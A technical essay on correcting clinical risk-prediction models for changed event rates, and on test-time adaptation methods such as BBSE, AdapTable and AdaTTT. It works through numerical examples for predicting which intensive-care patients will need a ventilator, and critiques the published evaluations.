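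$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi_T/(1-\pi_T)}{\pi_S/(1-\pi_S)}$$

The ventilation rate in Lu and Nemati's training cohort was 5.2%, or odds of 0.055. Suppose the rate at the target hospital is 11.8%, or odds of 0.134. The correction factor is the ratio of these odds, 2.44. If the model gives a patient a 20% risk, the correction raises her odds from 0.25 to 0.61, and her risk becomes 0.61/1.61, or about 38%. At the Boston database's rate of 15.4%, the factor would be 3.32 and her risk 45%.

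| Model's risk | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected risk | 2.4% | 11.4% | 21.3% | 37.9% | 70.9% | 90.7% |

The correction more than doubles small risks, barely changes large ones, and never raises a risk above 100%. In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) derive the same correction for any number of classes and describe it as already well known.

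The formula does not fix errors in the model's original risks, so risks that were too extreme at the source hospital will still be too extreme after the correction. The event rates must also be calculated for the same unit and outcome as the predictions. Vent.io predicts every hour, so the relevant rate is the share of hourly predictions followed by ventilation within 24 hours, not the share of admissions that end in ventilation. The ratio between the two shares can vary from hospital to hospital because lengths of stay do.

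### Ranking, calibration and alerts

Multiplying everyone's odds by the same positive number leaves the AUROC unchanged, just as tripling the five invented patients' risks did. Multiplying those patients' original odds by 2.44 raises their risks to 51%, 38%, 21%, 11% and 5%. The expected number of events rises from 0.67 to 1.26, and a 25% threshold produces two alerts instead of one.

Raising the risks has the same effect on alerts as lowering the threshold. A threshold of 25% on the corrected risks triggers the same alerts as one of 12% on the original risks. A hospital that sets its threshold by the number of alerts its nurses can handle will therefore get the same alerts with or without the correction. The correction matters when staff use the predicted risk as a probability, for example to discuss a patient's prospects with her family, or when a protocol requires an action above a fixed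 risk.

Under label shift, an uncorrected model with its old threshold also works better than its calibration suggests. The share of ventilated patients above the threshold stays the same, because it depends only on what those patients look like, and that hasn't changed. Suppose a model's threshold catches 60% of patients who go on a ventilator and triggers alerts for 10% of those who don't. At a hospital with an event rate of 5.2%, 12.6 of every 100 patients trigger an alert, and a quarter of those alerts are right. At a hospital with a rate of 11.8%, the model still catches 60% of cases, 15.9 of every 100 patients trigger an alert, and 45% of the alerts are right.

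### Estimating the event rate without outcomes

The correction needs the target hospital's event rate, but not individual patients' outcomes. Many hospitals can count how many patients they ventilated last year, even if nobody has linked those patients to the model's inputs. Otherwise the rate has to be estimated from the model's output on the new patients.

Averaging the predicted risks doesn't give the target hospital's event rate. Suppose the model in the last example gives only two risks, one for patients with an alert and one for the rest. If it is calibrated at the source hospital, these are 24.8% and 2.4%. At the target hospital, where 15.9% of patients trigger alerts, the average predicted risk is 5.9%, half the true event rate of 11.8%. The average is too low because both risks are calibrated to the source hospital's lower event rate.

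Saerens and colleagues solve this by repeating the correction, using an algorithm called expectation-maximisation. It starts from the source rate, $\pi^{(0)}=\pi_S$. At each step $s$, the software corrects the risk of each of the $N$ new patients as if the current estimate were true, then takes the average as the next estimate:

$$\pi^{(s+1)}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}p_k^{(s)},\qquad \frac{p_k^{(s)}}{1-p_k^{(s)}}=\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}\times\frac{\pi^{(s)}/(1-\pi^{(s)})}{\pi_S/(1-\pi_S)}$$

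The procedure estimates the event rate that makes the new patients' data most probable. In the example, the estimate rises from 5.2% to 5.9%, 6.7% and then 7.4%. It reaches 10.5% after ten steps and levels off at 11.8%. Saerens and colleagues needed at most five steps in simulations with a model that separated its two classes better.

A second method uses the model's error rates instead of its probabilities. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call it black box shift estimation, or BBSE. At the source hospital, developers measure how often the model triggers alerts for patients with and without the event, using patients whom they left out of training. These shares, 60% and 10% in the example, stay the same under label shift. If a share $a$ of the target hospital's patients trigger alerts, then

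$$a=0.6\,\pi_T+0.1\,(1-\pi_T),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi_T=\frac{a-0.1}{0.6-0.1}.$$

With $a=0.159$, this gives 11.8% in one step. For more than two classes, BBSE solves the same kind of equation with a confusion matrix $C$, a table of how often each true class occurs together with each predicted class:

$$\hat w=\hat C^{-1}\hat\mu$$

Here $\hat\mu$ lists the share of target patients that the model assigns to each class, and $\hat w$ is the estimated ratio of target to source frequency for each class. Saerens and colleagues had already treated this method as the standard baseline. Lipton and colleagues, who acknowledge a 1966 forerunner in epidemiology, added error guarantees and tests with neural networks.

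Both methods assume label shift and need enough new patients. Expectation-maximisation also needs risks that are reasonably well calibrated at the source hospital. BBSE works with a badly calibrated model as long as alerts are more common among patients with the event than among the rest. However, putting the BBSE estimate into the odds formula still requires calibrated risks. Lipton and colleagues avoid this requirement by retraining the model on reweighted source data, though few hospitals would have that data.

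When events are rare, a model that predicts ventilation only if the risk exceeds 50% may never predict it, and the matrix BBSE uses then has no inverse. Lipton and colleagues suggest using the predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions. BBSE's estimate can also be negative, which happens in the example whenever fewer than 10% of patients trigger alerts. Lipton and colleagues set negative estimates to zero.

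Chance errors are large too. Vent.io's first month had 276 encounters. With that many patients, the 95% interval around the 11.8% estimate would run from about 3% to 20%, even if the developers knew the 60% and 10% exactly. The theoretical guarantee doesn't help at this scale, because it requires $n>80\ln n/\sigma_{\min}^2$ labelled source patients, where $\sigma_{\min}$ measures how well the model separates the classes and can't exceed the frequency of the rarest one. At an event rate of 5.2%, even a perfect model would need about 380,000 patients, though the bound is conservative and the method can work with far fewer.

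### How well the estimates work

Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on three small medical datasets. They trained neural networks on 50 cases of each class and then removed cases from the remaining data until the rarer class made up 20%. The table gives averages over 100 networks per dataset.

| Dataset | Estimated rate, expectation-maximisation | Estimated rate, confusion matrix | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected by expectation-maximisation | Accuracy, corrected with true rate |
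|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

The estimates are decent, and the corrected networks are nearly as accurate as those that used the true rate. But assigning every case to the more common class would have been right 80% of the time, which is better than every diabetes and liver result in the table. More importantly, removing cases at random within a class guarantees label shift. Lipton and colleagues also created their shifts by resampling, using handwritten digits and small photographs. These tests show that the methods work when the label shift assumption holds, but not how often it holds between real hospitals.

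### When the event rate rises for another reason

Label shift is most plausible when the event causes the measurements. Lipton and colleagues use the example of pneumonia, which causes coughing and changes on a chest X-ray. An outbreak makes pneumonia more common without changing what it looks like, so a cough becomes stronger evidence of it.

Ventilation doesn't fit this pattern, because ventilation tomorrow can't affect today's blood results. Lung disease affects both, and doctors base the decision to ventilate partly on the measurements. Lipton and colleagues note that neither label shift nor covariate shift holds exactly when an unobserved factor affects both inputs and outcome, although label shift may still be a good approximation. In their ventilator study, Lu and Nemati allow both the measurements and the event rate to change.

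Suppose instead that the target hospital's event rate is 11.8% because it admits more patients of the kind that trigger alerts, while a patient with given measurements has the same risk as at the source hospital. About 42% of patients would then trigger alerts. The model's risks are already correct, but BBSE gives an event rate of (0.42 − 0.10)/0.50, or 64%, and expectation-maximisation settles on the same figure. With this estimate, the odds formula would turn a correct risk of 20% into 89%. Even with the true rate of 11.8%, the formula would raise that risk to 38%.

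A hospital that has counted its events can tell these two cases apart by comparing the average predicted risk with the true event rate. Under label shift, the average prediction is 5.9%, well below the true rate. In the second case it is 11.8%, which matches. For hospitals without the count, Lipton and colleagues propose a partial check on the inputs. The software reweights the source patients by the estimated ratios and tests whether their measurements then resemble those of the new patients. If a large difference remains, label shift is a poor description.

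Saerens and colleagues also propose a likelihood-ratio test of whether the event rate has changed at all, because an unnecessary correction can do harm, though in their simulations it lowered accuracy only from 87.0% to 86.9%. But the test assumes label shift, so in the second case it would give a significant result, which would favor applying the correction.

### AdapTable

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) built event-rate correction into *AdapTable*, a test-time adaptation method for tabular data, partly because of a finding by Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. TableShift is a collection of 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, each with training and test data from different groups of people. Across these tasks and 19 kinds of model, the loss of accuracy had a 0.71 correlation with the change in event rate.

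That finding is weaker support for label-shift correction than it seems. Gardner and colleagues use "label shift" for any change in the event rate, whether or not patients with the event look the same in both groups. Accuracy also depends directly on the event rate. A model that predicts "no event" for everybody loses ten percentage points of accuracy when the rate rises from 5% to 15%, although the model is unchanged. In the same study, training methods designed to resist label shift often lowered accuracy on both the training and the test groups.

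AdapTable changes only the model's output. It processes patients in batches of 64 and has two parts, a calibrator and an event-rate handler.

The calibrator is a small extra network, which the developers train on source data after the main model. It estimates how uncertain each patient's prediction is from the prediction itself and the differences between the batch's measurements and the source averages. The software then divides the log-odds of the most uncertain quarter of the batch by a factor, which moves those risks toward 50%, and multiplies the log-odds of the most certain quarter by the same factor, which moves them away from 50%. It leaves the middle half unchanged. The factor depends only on the source event rate. At a rate of 5.2% it is 1.59, so a 2% risk in the most certain quarter becomes 0.2%.

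The event-rate handler estimates the event rate in the batch and uses it to apply the odds correction. To estimate the rate, the handler converts every prediction to what it would be if half of all patients had the event, and then averages these. It gives this average a weight of 0.9 and a running estimate from earlier batches a weight of 0.1. The final prediction is the average of the risks before and after the correction.

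This estimate is too high for a rare event unless the model separates the two groups almost perfectly. For the two-risk ventilator model without the calibrator, at a hospital where the event rate is still 5.2%, the handler's estimate is about 36%. A predicted risk of 20% then rises to about 46%, and the predicted risk for patients with an alert rises from 24.8%, which is correct, to 51%.

The 51% matters because Kim and colleagues measure success by balanced accuracy and macro F1. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of patients with the event and the share of patients without it whom the model classifies correctly, so calling everybody negative scores 50%. If a risk above 50% counts as a positive prediction, AdapTable would raise balanced accuracy in this example from 50% to 75%, even though nothing had changed at the hospital and the original risks were right. Macro F1 averages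 a score over the two classes, and that score combines the share of a class's cases that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are right.

The AdapTable paper tests its method on six TableShift datasets. Four concern credit, voting, lead in children's blood, and diabetes. The other two use hospital records, one to predict readmission within 30 days and the other death in intensive care. The first five rows below use the same small neural network, and the last two use CatBoost, a method based on decision trees. All figures are percentages.

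| Method | Readmission, balanced accuracy | Readmission, F1 | ICU mortality, balanced accuracy | ICU mortality, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, unadapted | 61.1 | 60.2 | 56.3 | 58.1 |
| TTT++ | 61.1 | 60.2 | 56.6 | 58.5 |
| TENT | 60.2 | 58.3 | 55.1 | 56.3 |
| SAR | 57.1 | 51.3 | 51.1 | 49.1 |
| AdapTable | 61.7 | 61.7 | 65.9 | 65.4 |
| CatBoost, unadapted | 63.4 | 61.8 | 81.4 | 59.8 |
| CatBoost with AdapTable | 65.4 | 62.5 | 82.6 | 64.8 |

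AdapTable made little difference for readmission but a large one for mortality. TTT++ performed almost the same as the unadapted network, and TENT and SAR performed worse. The TTT++ result is probably weak evidence about the method, because Kim and colleagues used a very small step size and reset the model after each batch, so the updates may have been too small to matter.

On ICU mortality, unadapted CatBoost had a balanced accuracy 15 points higher than the adapted network, though its F1 was lower. Choosing a better model therefore improved balanced accuracy more than adapting a weak one. The comparison does not include AUROC, so it is unclear whether AdapTable improved the ranking of patients or mainly raised more of their predicted risks above the 50% threshold. AdapTable can make the ranking better or worse because its calibrator treats patients differently and each batch gets its own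 correction factor.

Neither hospital dataset is split by hospital. The readmission data come from 130 US hospitals but are split by admission source, with patients admitted from the emergency room as the test group. The mortality data come from MIMIC-III, the older Boston database, and are split by insurance type, with Medicare and Medicaid patients as the test group. TableShift's other medical tasks aren't split by hospital either. These results therefore can't show how AdapTable would handle another hospital's testing habits or treatment rules.

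### The blood-cell study

*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, 2026) tested what happens when the event rate and the measurements change together. For each of 15 existing image networks, the study trained a simple classifier on the network's features to recognise five types of white blood cell, using images from one laboratory's scanner. Macro F1 was between 0.98 and 0.997 on new images from that scanner, and 34% to 72% lower on three datasets from other equipment.

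They then tried several corrections that need no labels, using six mixes of cell types for each of the three datasets, or 18 scenarios in all. One mix had equal numbers of all five types, and another resembled normal blood, with 62% neutrophils (the most common white cell), 30% lymphocytes and 1% basophils.

One correction was feature standardisation, which recentres and rescales each feature using the new batch's mean and standard deviation, much as TENT does. It helped on balanced and mildly skewed mixes, so testing only on balanced data would not have revealed that it did harm in 6 of the 18 scenarios. It lowered macro F1 by about 0.07 on the normal-blood mix and 0.08 on a mix with 80% neutrophils.

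Suppose a feature is 1 for neutrophils and −1 for all other cells, and a new scanner adds 0.5 to every value. In a batch that is half neutrophils, the mean is 0.5, and subtracting it restores the original values exactly. In a batch that is 80% neutrophils, the mean is 1.1. Subtracting it puts neutrophils at 0.4 and the other cells at −1.6, so neutrophils are close to the classifier's boundary at zero, and many will fall on the wrong side. This happens because the batch mean depends on the cell proportions as well as the scanner.

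BBSE is designed to correct for changed class proportions, but it lowered macro F1 in all 18 scenarios, by 0.035 on average. It relies on the classifier making the same kinds of mistake on the new images as on the old ones, which was not the case with the new scanners. On one dataset, a classifier labelled 57% of lymphocytes as neutrophils and only 16% correctly. An estimate based on the old error rates attributes the extra neutrophil predictions to a higher proportion of neutrophils. The correction then raises the predicted probability of "neutrophil" for every cell, so even more lymphocytes are misclassified as neutrophils.

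Sharma and Tapadiva's second reason is that macro F1 counts each cell type equally, so favouring the common types can lower the score even when the estimated proportions are right. The study doesn't separate the two effects, so the loss of 0.035 may overstate the harm to the probabilities.

Their own method did better. It averages the features within each predicted cell type and then takes the mean of those averages, so common and rare types count equally. In the simplified example, this gives 0.5 for any mix if the predictions are right. The average gain was 0.059, and it was positive in all 18 scenarios, though not for every network. Adding BBSE brought no further gain. With batches of 16 cells, the method made results worse in up to 46% of random draws.

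A change in a hospital's measurement habits could mislead BBSE in the same way. Suppose the ventilation rate is still 5.2%, but the target hospital orders tests differently, and the model now triggers alerts for 13% of unventilated patients, up from 10%. About 15.4% of all patients trigger alerts, and BBSE estimates an event rate of 10.9%. The odds correction would then raise a patient's predicted risk from 20% to 36%, although the event is no more common than before.

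## Did test-time training help predict the need for a ventilator at other hospitals?

Lu and Nemati tested a method they call AdaTTT (adaptive test-time training) on ventilator prediction, in a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. It ranked patients slightly better than an unadapted model in all three groups of test patients. In two of those groups, seven of the eight existing methods they tried did worse than no adaptation. Test-time training can change how patients are ranked because it changes the features the model computes from each record. Correcting the event rate for a whole hospital leaves the ranking unchanged, so it can't recover a loss of AUROC.

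### The patients

| Group | Stays in intensive care | Went on a ventilator | AUROC without adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development, Site A | 24,943 | 1,308 (5.2%) | not applicable |
| Test, Site A | 1,835 | 104 (5.7%) | 0.8401 |
| Test, Site B | 2,564 | 141 (5.5%) | 0.8375 |
| Test, MIMIC-IV | 2,069 | 244 (11.8%) | 0.7528 |

Lu and Nemati developed their model on patients who were in intensive care at Site A between 2016 and 2023. They left out stays shorter than five hours, patients on a ventilator before they reached intensive care, and patients with a do-not-resuscitate order. They also removed the 24 hours around any surgery, since patients often go on a ventilator for the operation.

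Site A's test patients came to the same hospital in the first half of 2024. Results for this group show whether the model still works in a later period, not whether it works at a different hospital, although the paper counts all three groups as external. Site B is a different hospital, with patients from January 2023 to August 2024.

The paper doesn't name the two sites. *Comparing high-flow nasal cannula and non-invasive ventilation in critical care* (Lu, Miller and colleagues, 2025), from the same research group, used records from UC San Diego for 2016 to 2023 and from UC Irvine for January 2023 to August 2024, with very similar inclusion rules. Site A is therefore probably San Diego and Site B Irvine, both academic centres of the same university. That study also included Irvine patients from 2021 to 2022. Vent.io, the group's original ventilator model, had an AUROC of 0.842 on them without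 adaptation.

That figure is as good as AdaTTT's result at Site B, though the patients are not exactly the same. The unadapted model did almost as well at Site B (AUROC 0.8375) as on new patients at its home hospital (0.8401). Its performance fell substantially only on MIMIC-IV, so that dataset is the only real test of whether adaptation can repair such a loss.

### How AdaTTT works

AdaTTT uses the same inputs as Vent.io and a similar network. The first layer reduces the weight of each reading as it gets older, at a rate learned separately for each measurement. An encoder then computes features, and a prediction head turns them into the probability of ventilation within 24 hours.

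The auxiliary head reconstructs the patient's record from the features and recovers measurements that the software has hidden, a task called masked-feature modelling. Ordinary test-time training, as Lu and Nemati implemented it, uses the same two tasks but hides every measurement with the same probability. AdaTTT does this too during a warm-up phase of training, with a probability of 0.5, and then hides measurements more often if they matter more for predicting ventilation. Breathing rate is one of Vent.io's most influential inputs, so AdaTTT would hide it often, and the encoder would have to learn how it relates to the rest of the record.

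At the target hospital, the software recalculates the importance of each measurement during the updates for each patient. In Lu and Nemati's example patient, the weight given to breathing rate rose from step to step, while the weights of other measurements stayed about the same.

The second part of the method keeps the features close to those of the source hospital's patients. During training, the network learns four prototypes, points in feature space that represent typical kinds of patient. A penalty stops the network from assigning every patient to the same prototype. The prototypes serve the same purpose as the stored mean and covariance in TTT++.

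When a new patient arrives, the software compares her features with the prototypes by optimal transport, a way of measuring how much work it takes to move one set of points onto another. Her record gives only one point, so the software adds three copies of it with random noise, and the spread of the prototypes determines how much noise. Let $c_{ij}$ be the distance between copy $i$ and prototype $j$, and let $\gamma_{ij}$ be the share of the total weight that moves from one to the other. With equal weights, the general form of the problem is

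$$\min_{\gamma\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,c_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j\gamma_{ij}\le\tfrac14,\quad \sum_i\gamma_{ij}\le\tfrac14,\quad \sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}=m.$$

If $m=1$, every prototype has to receive its full quarter of the weight. Lu and Nemati use partial transport, with $m<1$, so some of the weight can stay where it is.

A simplified case shows why that is useful. Suppose there is one feature, the prototypes are at 0, 1, 2 and 10, and the patient is at 1. This example ignores the noise and uses squared distances. Full transport sends a quarter of her weight to each prototype, so the transport cost is lowest at their average, 3.25. Reducing the cost would therefore move her toward a kind of patient she doesn't resemble. If the software has to move only three quarters of the weight, it leaves out the prototype at 10, and the cost is lowest at 1, where she already is.

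The software combines the transport cost with the auxiliary losses and takes five gradient steps on the encoder. It resets the encoder after every prediction, even between consecutive hours for the same patient.

One gradient step takes 0.29 seconds on average, so a prediction takes about 1.5 seconds. A 30-bed unit would need less than a minute of computing time per hour.

### The gain in ranking

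| Method | Site A | Site B | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.8401 | 0.8375 | 0.7528 |
| CoTTA | 0.8312 | 0.8381 | 0.7660 |
| T3A | 0.8250 | 0.8310 | 0.7610 |
| SAR | 0.8430 | 0.8320 | 0.7572 |
| TENT, ordinary test-time training, TTT++, ClusT3 and NC-TTT (range) | 0.8219–0.8255 | 0.8199–0.8362 | 0.7434–0.7645 |
| AdaTTT without transport | 0.8461 | 0.8398 | 0.7684 |
| AdaTTT without dynamic masking | 0.8454 | 0.8384 | 0.7679 |
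| AdaTTT | 0.8502 | 0.8410 | 0.7717 |

AdaTTT raises AUROC over no adaptation by 0.010 at Site A, 0.0035 at Site B and 0.019 on MIMIC-IV. A gain of 0.010 means that, of every 1,000 pairs of one case with the event and one without, the model orders ten more correctly. The gain on MIMIC-IV closes about a fifth of the gap between the unadapted model's AUROC there and at Site A. Lam and colleagues report that further training on Boston patients with known outcomes raised Vent.io's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.873.

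The gains don't fit the method's purpose very well. If AdaTTT mainly corrected for differences between hospitals, it should help least at Site A, where the hospital is the same as in training, but it helped about three times as much there as at Site B. Changes over time at Site A might explain some of this, but so might other parts of AdaTTT, such as the extra training tasks.

Lu and Nemati's standard errors for AdaTTT, 0.0005 to 0.0008, understate the uncertainty in its gains. They come from repeating the test-time training 20 times, so they reflect the random choice of hidden measurements and noise. They leave out the uncertainty from having only 104 to 244 ventilated patients in each group and from training the network only once.

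Lu and Nemati also show one Site A patient whose predicted risk climbs as ventilation approaches, and they attribute the climb to adaptation. The figure alone doesn't show that adaptation caused it. The software restores the weights after every prediction, so updates don't accumulate from hour to hour. Her measurements were presumably getting worse, which would raise her predicted risk under an unadapted model too. The unadapted model's predictions for the same hours would show how much the updates contributed.

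### Why the existing methods did badly

Of the eight existing methods, only SAR beat the unadapted model at Site A, and only CoTTA did at Site B, by 0.0006. Ordinary test-time training and TTT++ did worse than the unadapted model at both sites. On MIMIC-IV, where there was more to correct, five of the eight beat the unadapted model. CoTTA did best of the five, with about 70% of AdaTTT's gain.

Lu and Nemati attribute the failures to the assumptions behind each method. TENT makes the model more confident, which does harm if the patient is unlike those in training and the prediction is wrong. Ordinary test-time training treats all measurements as equally worth recovering. TTT++ forces the new features to match the mean and covariance of the source hospital's features, which is too rigid if the hospitals differ in complicated ways. T3A adjusts only the last step of the model. ClusT3 and NC-TTT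 were also developed on images. ClusT3 adapts by sorting features into discrete codes, which suits continuous measurements like blood pressure poorly. NC-TTT trains the model to distinguish real features from noisy ones, and a sensible kind of noise is hard to specify for patient records.

These explanations are plausible, but Lu and Nemati didn't test them separately, and the way they set up the comparison may explain part of the result. To be fair to all methods, they gave every gradient-based method five steps with the same schedule of step sizes and a reset after each prediction. This suits AdaTTT, which is built to adapt to one record at a time, much better than CoTTA, which is designed to learn slowly from a long stream of cases. If CoTTA's teacher keeps 99.9% of its old weights at each step, it will have moved only 0.5% of the way toward the student before the reset. TENT and SAR also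 normally keep what they learn from one prediction to the next.

Lu and Nemati also applied SAR to batch normalisation, although its designers intended it for networks that normalise within each case. The software had to compute the batch statistics from a buffer of recent patients. CoTTA needs altered versions of each input, so they hid some of the measurements instead of rotating or recolouring an image. These are reasonable choices for patient records. But the study compares eight adapted versions of the methods under one protocol, and a different step size or a longer memory could change their ranking.

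Lu and Nemati rightly tuned buffer sizes and confidence thresholds on development patients, not on the test hospitals' outcomes. A hospital with no outcome data yet would have to do the same.

### Calibration

| Method | Site A | Site B | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.089 | 0.089 | 0.111 |
| AdaTTT | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.106 |
| Same risk for everybody, equal to the event rate | 0.053 | 0.052 | 0.104 |

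The first two rows are the Brier scores that Lu and Nemati report. AdaTTT has the lowest score of any method in all three groups, 0.003 to 0.005 below no adaptation. The reported standard errors are 0.02 to 0.04, several times as large as this improvement. If these are correct, Brier scores must have varied by about 0.09 or more from run to run, which is hard to reconcile with AUROCs that barely changed. The standard errors may be misprints.

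The last row is more worrying. It shows the score a hospital would get by giving every patient the group's event rate, and that score is better than that of every method in the study, including AdaTTT. The difference is large at Sites A and B.

This calculation counts each stay once. Lu and Nemati may have scored hourly predictions, for which the event rate can be different. But about 10% of the hours would have to be labeled positive for a constant prediction to score 0.089. The hourly rate is probably lower than the 5% to 6% rate per stay, because patients who avoid the ventilator contribute more hours. In Vent.io's development data, the median unventilated patient spent 52 hours in intensive care, while ventilated patients went on the ventilator after a median of 28 hours.

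A model that ranks patients well but has a worse Brier score than a constant prediction must give poorly calibrated risks. With the same ranking and perfect calibration, the Brier score at Site A would be below 0.053. Recalibrating the model could therefore lower the score by more than 0.03, about ten times the reduction from AdaTTT. A hospital could get part of this improvement from the odds correction if the risks are simply too high or too low overall.

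### Which measurements to hide

Lu and Nemati also removed parts of AdaTTT to see which ones mattered. The table gives the AUROC for each variant.

| Variant | Site A | Site B | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.8401 | 0.8375 | 0.7528 |
| Random masking | 0.8245 | 0.8260 | 0.7421 |
| Reconstruction task only | 0.8353 | 0.8247 | 0.7500 |
| Masked-feature task only | 0.8471 | 0.8318 | 0.7624 |
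| Full AdaTTT | 0.8502 | 0.8410 | 0.7717 |

Test-time training with random masking did worse than no adaptation at every site, by 0.011 to 0.016. At Sites A and B, this drop was larger than the gain from full AdaTTT. The benefit of test-time training here therefore depended on the masking used in the auxiliary task. A hospital without recorded outcomes could not have told from its own data that it had chosen the wrong masking, because the auxiliary loss might fall with either choice.

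Reconstruction alone also did worse than no adaptation in all three groups. The masked-feature task alone did better than no adaptation at Site A and on MIMIC-IV but worse at Site B. Only the combination did better than no adaptation in all three groups.

It is hard to say how much of the benefit comes from hiding the important measurements, because two variants that both lack dynamic masking got different scores. The variant without dynamic masking in the earlier table of methods scored 0.8454 at Site A and 0.7679 on MIMIC-IV, while the variant with random masking scored 0.8245 and 0.7421. The two must differ in some other way, and the gaps between them, 0.021 at Site A and 0.026 on MIMIC-IV, are larger than AdaTTT's whole gain over the unadapted model.

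The prototypes mattered less. When Lu and Nemati replaced the learned prototypes with the averages of four clusters of the source patients' features, computed after training, AUROC fell by 0.0045 at Site A, 0.0005 at Site B and 0.0032 on MIMIC-IV. In the variant without dynamic masking, the cluster averages did better than the learned prototypes on MIMIC-IV, at 0.7705 against 0.7679, so their conclusion that learned prototypes are consistently better isn't quite right.

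The number of prototypes made little difference at Site A. More prototypes helped slightly at Site B and on MIMIC-IV, which Lu and Nemati think have more varied patients. They point out that a hospital can't know in advance how varied its patients are, so the number may need adjusting locally.

They also varied the length of the warm-up and the weights of four terms in the loss, and AUROC never changed by more than 0.0007. For example, raising the weight of the transport cost from 0.1 to 1 changed it by at most 0.0004. Removing transport lowered AUROC by 0.0041 at Site A. Apparently, either a small weight on transport works as well as a large one, or the variant without transport also differs in how the network was trained.

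Weighting by importance is also risky because the important measurements may differ between hospitals. Lam and colleagues found that Vent.io relied heavily on albumin and the share of lymphocytes in San Diego, while on MIMIC-IV blood acidity and oxygen pressure replaced them among the top inputs. AdaTTT can update its importances for each patient, but it bases them on the model's own predictions. If the model relies on the wrong measurements at a new hospital, the masking will favour them too.

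### What the error bounds prove

Lu and Nemati also give a theoretical argument for choosing an auxiliary task close to the main one. Let $Y_m$ be the outcome, $Y_s$ the answer to the auxiliary task (here, the hidden measurements) and $Z$ the features after adaptation. $H(Y_m\mid Y_s)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the outcome for somebody who knows the auxiliary answer. Their result for a yes-or-no outcome is

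$$H_b^{-1}\big(H(Y_m\mid Y_s)\big)\ \le\ p_e\ \le\ \tfrac12\,H(Y_m\mid Y_s).$$

Here $p_e$ is an error rate, and $H_b^{-1}$ converts bits of uncertainty into the corresponding error rate, up to 50%. The more the auxiliary answer reveals about the outcome, the lower both limits are. This is the reason for hiding the measurements that matter most for ventilation.

However, $p_e$ is the error of the best possible classifier that uses the features $Z$, and AdaTTT doesn't use that classifier because it keeps the prediction head from the source hospital. In the worked example with a single weight, the feature was $z=wx_1$, where $x_1$ is the breathing rate, and the head predicted a risk of $\text{sigmoid}(z-2)$. Suppose adaptation changed $w$ from 1 to −1. A new classifier could predict the outcome from the feature as well as before, but the frozen head would now give the lowest risk to the patients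 who breathe fastest. An AUROC of 0.85 would become 0.15, and the bounds would still hold. TTT++ was designed to address this problem, and AdaTTT's prototypes serve the same purpose, but the theory doesn't cover them.

The upper limit is also too loose for rare events. At the 5.2% event rate, a useless auxiliary task gives a limit of 14.7%. At MIMIC-IV's rate of 11.8%, the limit is 26%, but always predicting "no ventilator" is wrong only 11.8% of the time.

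To prove the upper limit, Lu and Nemati need the features to contain at least as much information about the outcome as the auxiliary answer does, or $I(Z;Y_m)\ge I(Y_s;Y_m)$. They derive this from an assumption equivalent to $I(Z;Y_m)\ge I(Z;Y_s)$, which means that the features contain at least as much information about the outcome as about the hidden measurements. That can't be true if the auxiliary task works at all. At an event rate of 5.2%, the outcome contains only 0.29 bits of information, while features that show whether just one hidden heart rate is above or below its median contain a full bit about the hidden measurements.

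The upper limit can still be justified, because the inequality it needs follows from another of the paper's assumptions, that the auxiliary answer adds no information about the outcome once the features are known. This assumption is at least a reasonable approximation if the encoder keeps the information that matters for ventilation.

The lower limit can't be defended in the same way, because it requires the features to be exactly as informative about the outcome as the auxiliary answer is. Suppose the hidden measurements had no relation to ventilation. At an event rate of 5.2%, the lower limit would then be an error of 5.2%, so no classifier using the features could do better than predicting "no ventilator" for every patient. But the encoder learned to predict ventilation at the source hospital, and five small steps on an unhelpful task wouldn't erase all of that.

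Both limits concern the error rate, but the experiments measure AUROC, and a low error rate does not guarantee a high AUROC when few patients have a risk above 50%. The experiment in which random masking failed is a better argument for hiding important measurements.

### Keeping the updates

Lu and Nemati also tried updating the model sequentially, with one gradient step for each new case and no reset. At Site B and on MIMIC-IV, the cumulative AUROC, which covers all patients up to a given point, rose at first and then gradually declined as more patients came in. On MIMIC-IV it reached 0.8027 before declining, compared with 0.7717 for AdaTTT with resets. They suspect that small errors in the updates accumulated and moved the model away from what it had learned in training.

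The early rise is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. A cumulative AUROC over the first few patients rests on very few events, so it fluctuates by chance, and 0.8027 is a high point picked from such a curve. To show that the model had improved, they would need the unadapted model's curve on the same patients in the same order, because that curve would also rise if the first patients happened to be easy to rank.

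A gradual shift in the predicted risks could also explain the decline. A cumulative AUROC compares patients whom the model scored at different times, with different model weights. If the updates slowly raised all predicted risks, a low-risk patient in the last month could get a higher score than a high-risk patient in the first. The AUROC would then fall even if the model still ranked the patients in the unit correctly on any given day. Staff would notice the shift as a growing number of alerts if the alert threshold stayed fixed.

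In either case, the results favour resetting, and all the main results for AdaTTT use it. Because the model is reset after every prediction, it can't use what it learned from earlier patients at a new hospital, even if they all differ from the source hospital's patients in the same way.

### What the unadapted baseline was

The "no adaptation" figures come from what Lu and Nemati call the pretrained model, but they don't make clear how it was trained. It could be a network trained only to predict ventilation, or it could be AdaTTT's own network, also trained on the auxiliary tasks and prototypes, with its test-time updates switched off. Only the second would be a control for the effect of those updates.

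They say that all methods had the same encoder and pretraining, but the details they list are the optimiser, the weight penalty and the stopping rule. The trained networks can't all have been identical, because ordinary test-time training hides measurements uniformly during training and has no prototypes, while AdaTTT hides them by importance and learns prototypes. So a single baseline can't be the no-update control for both.

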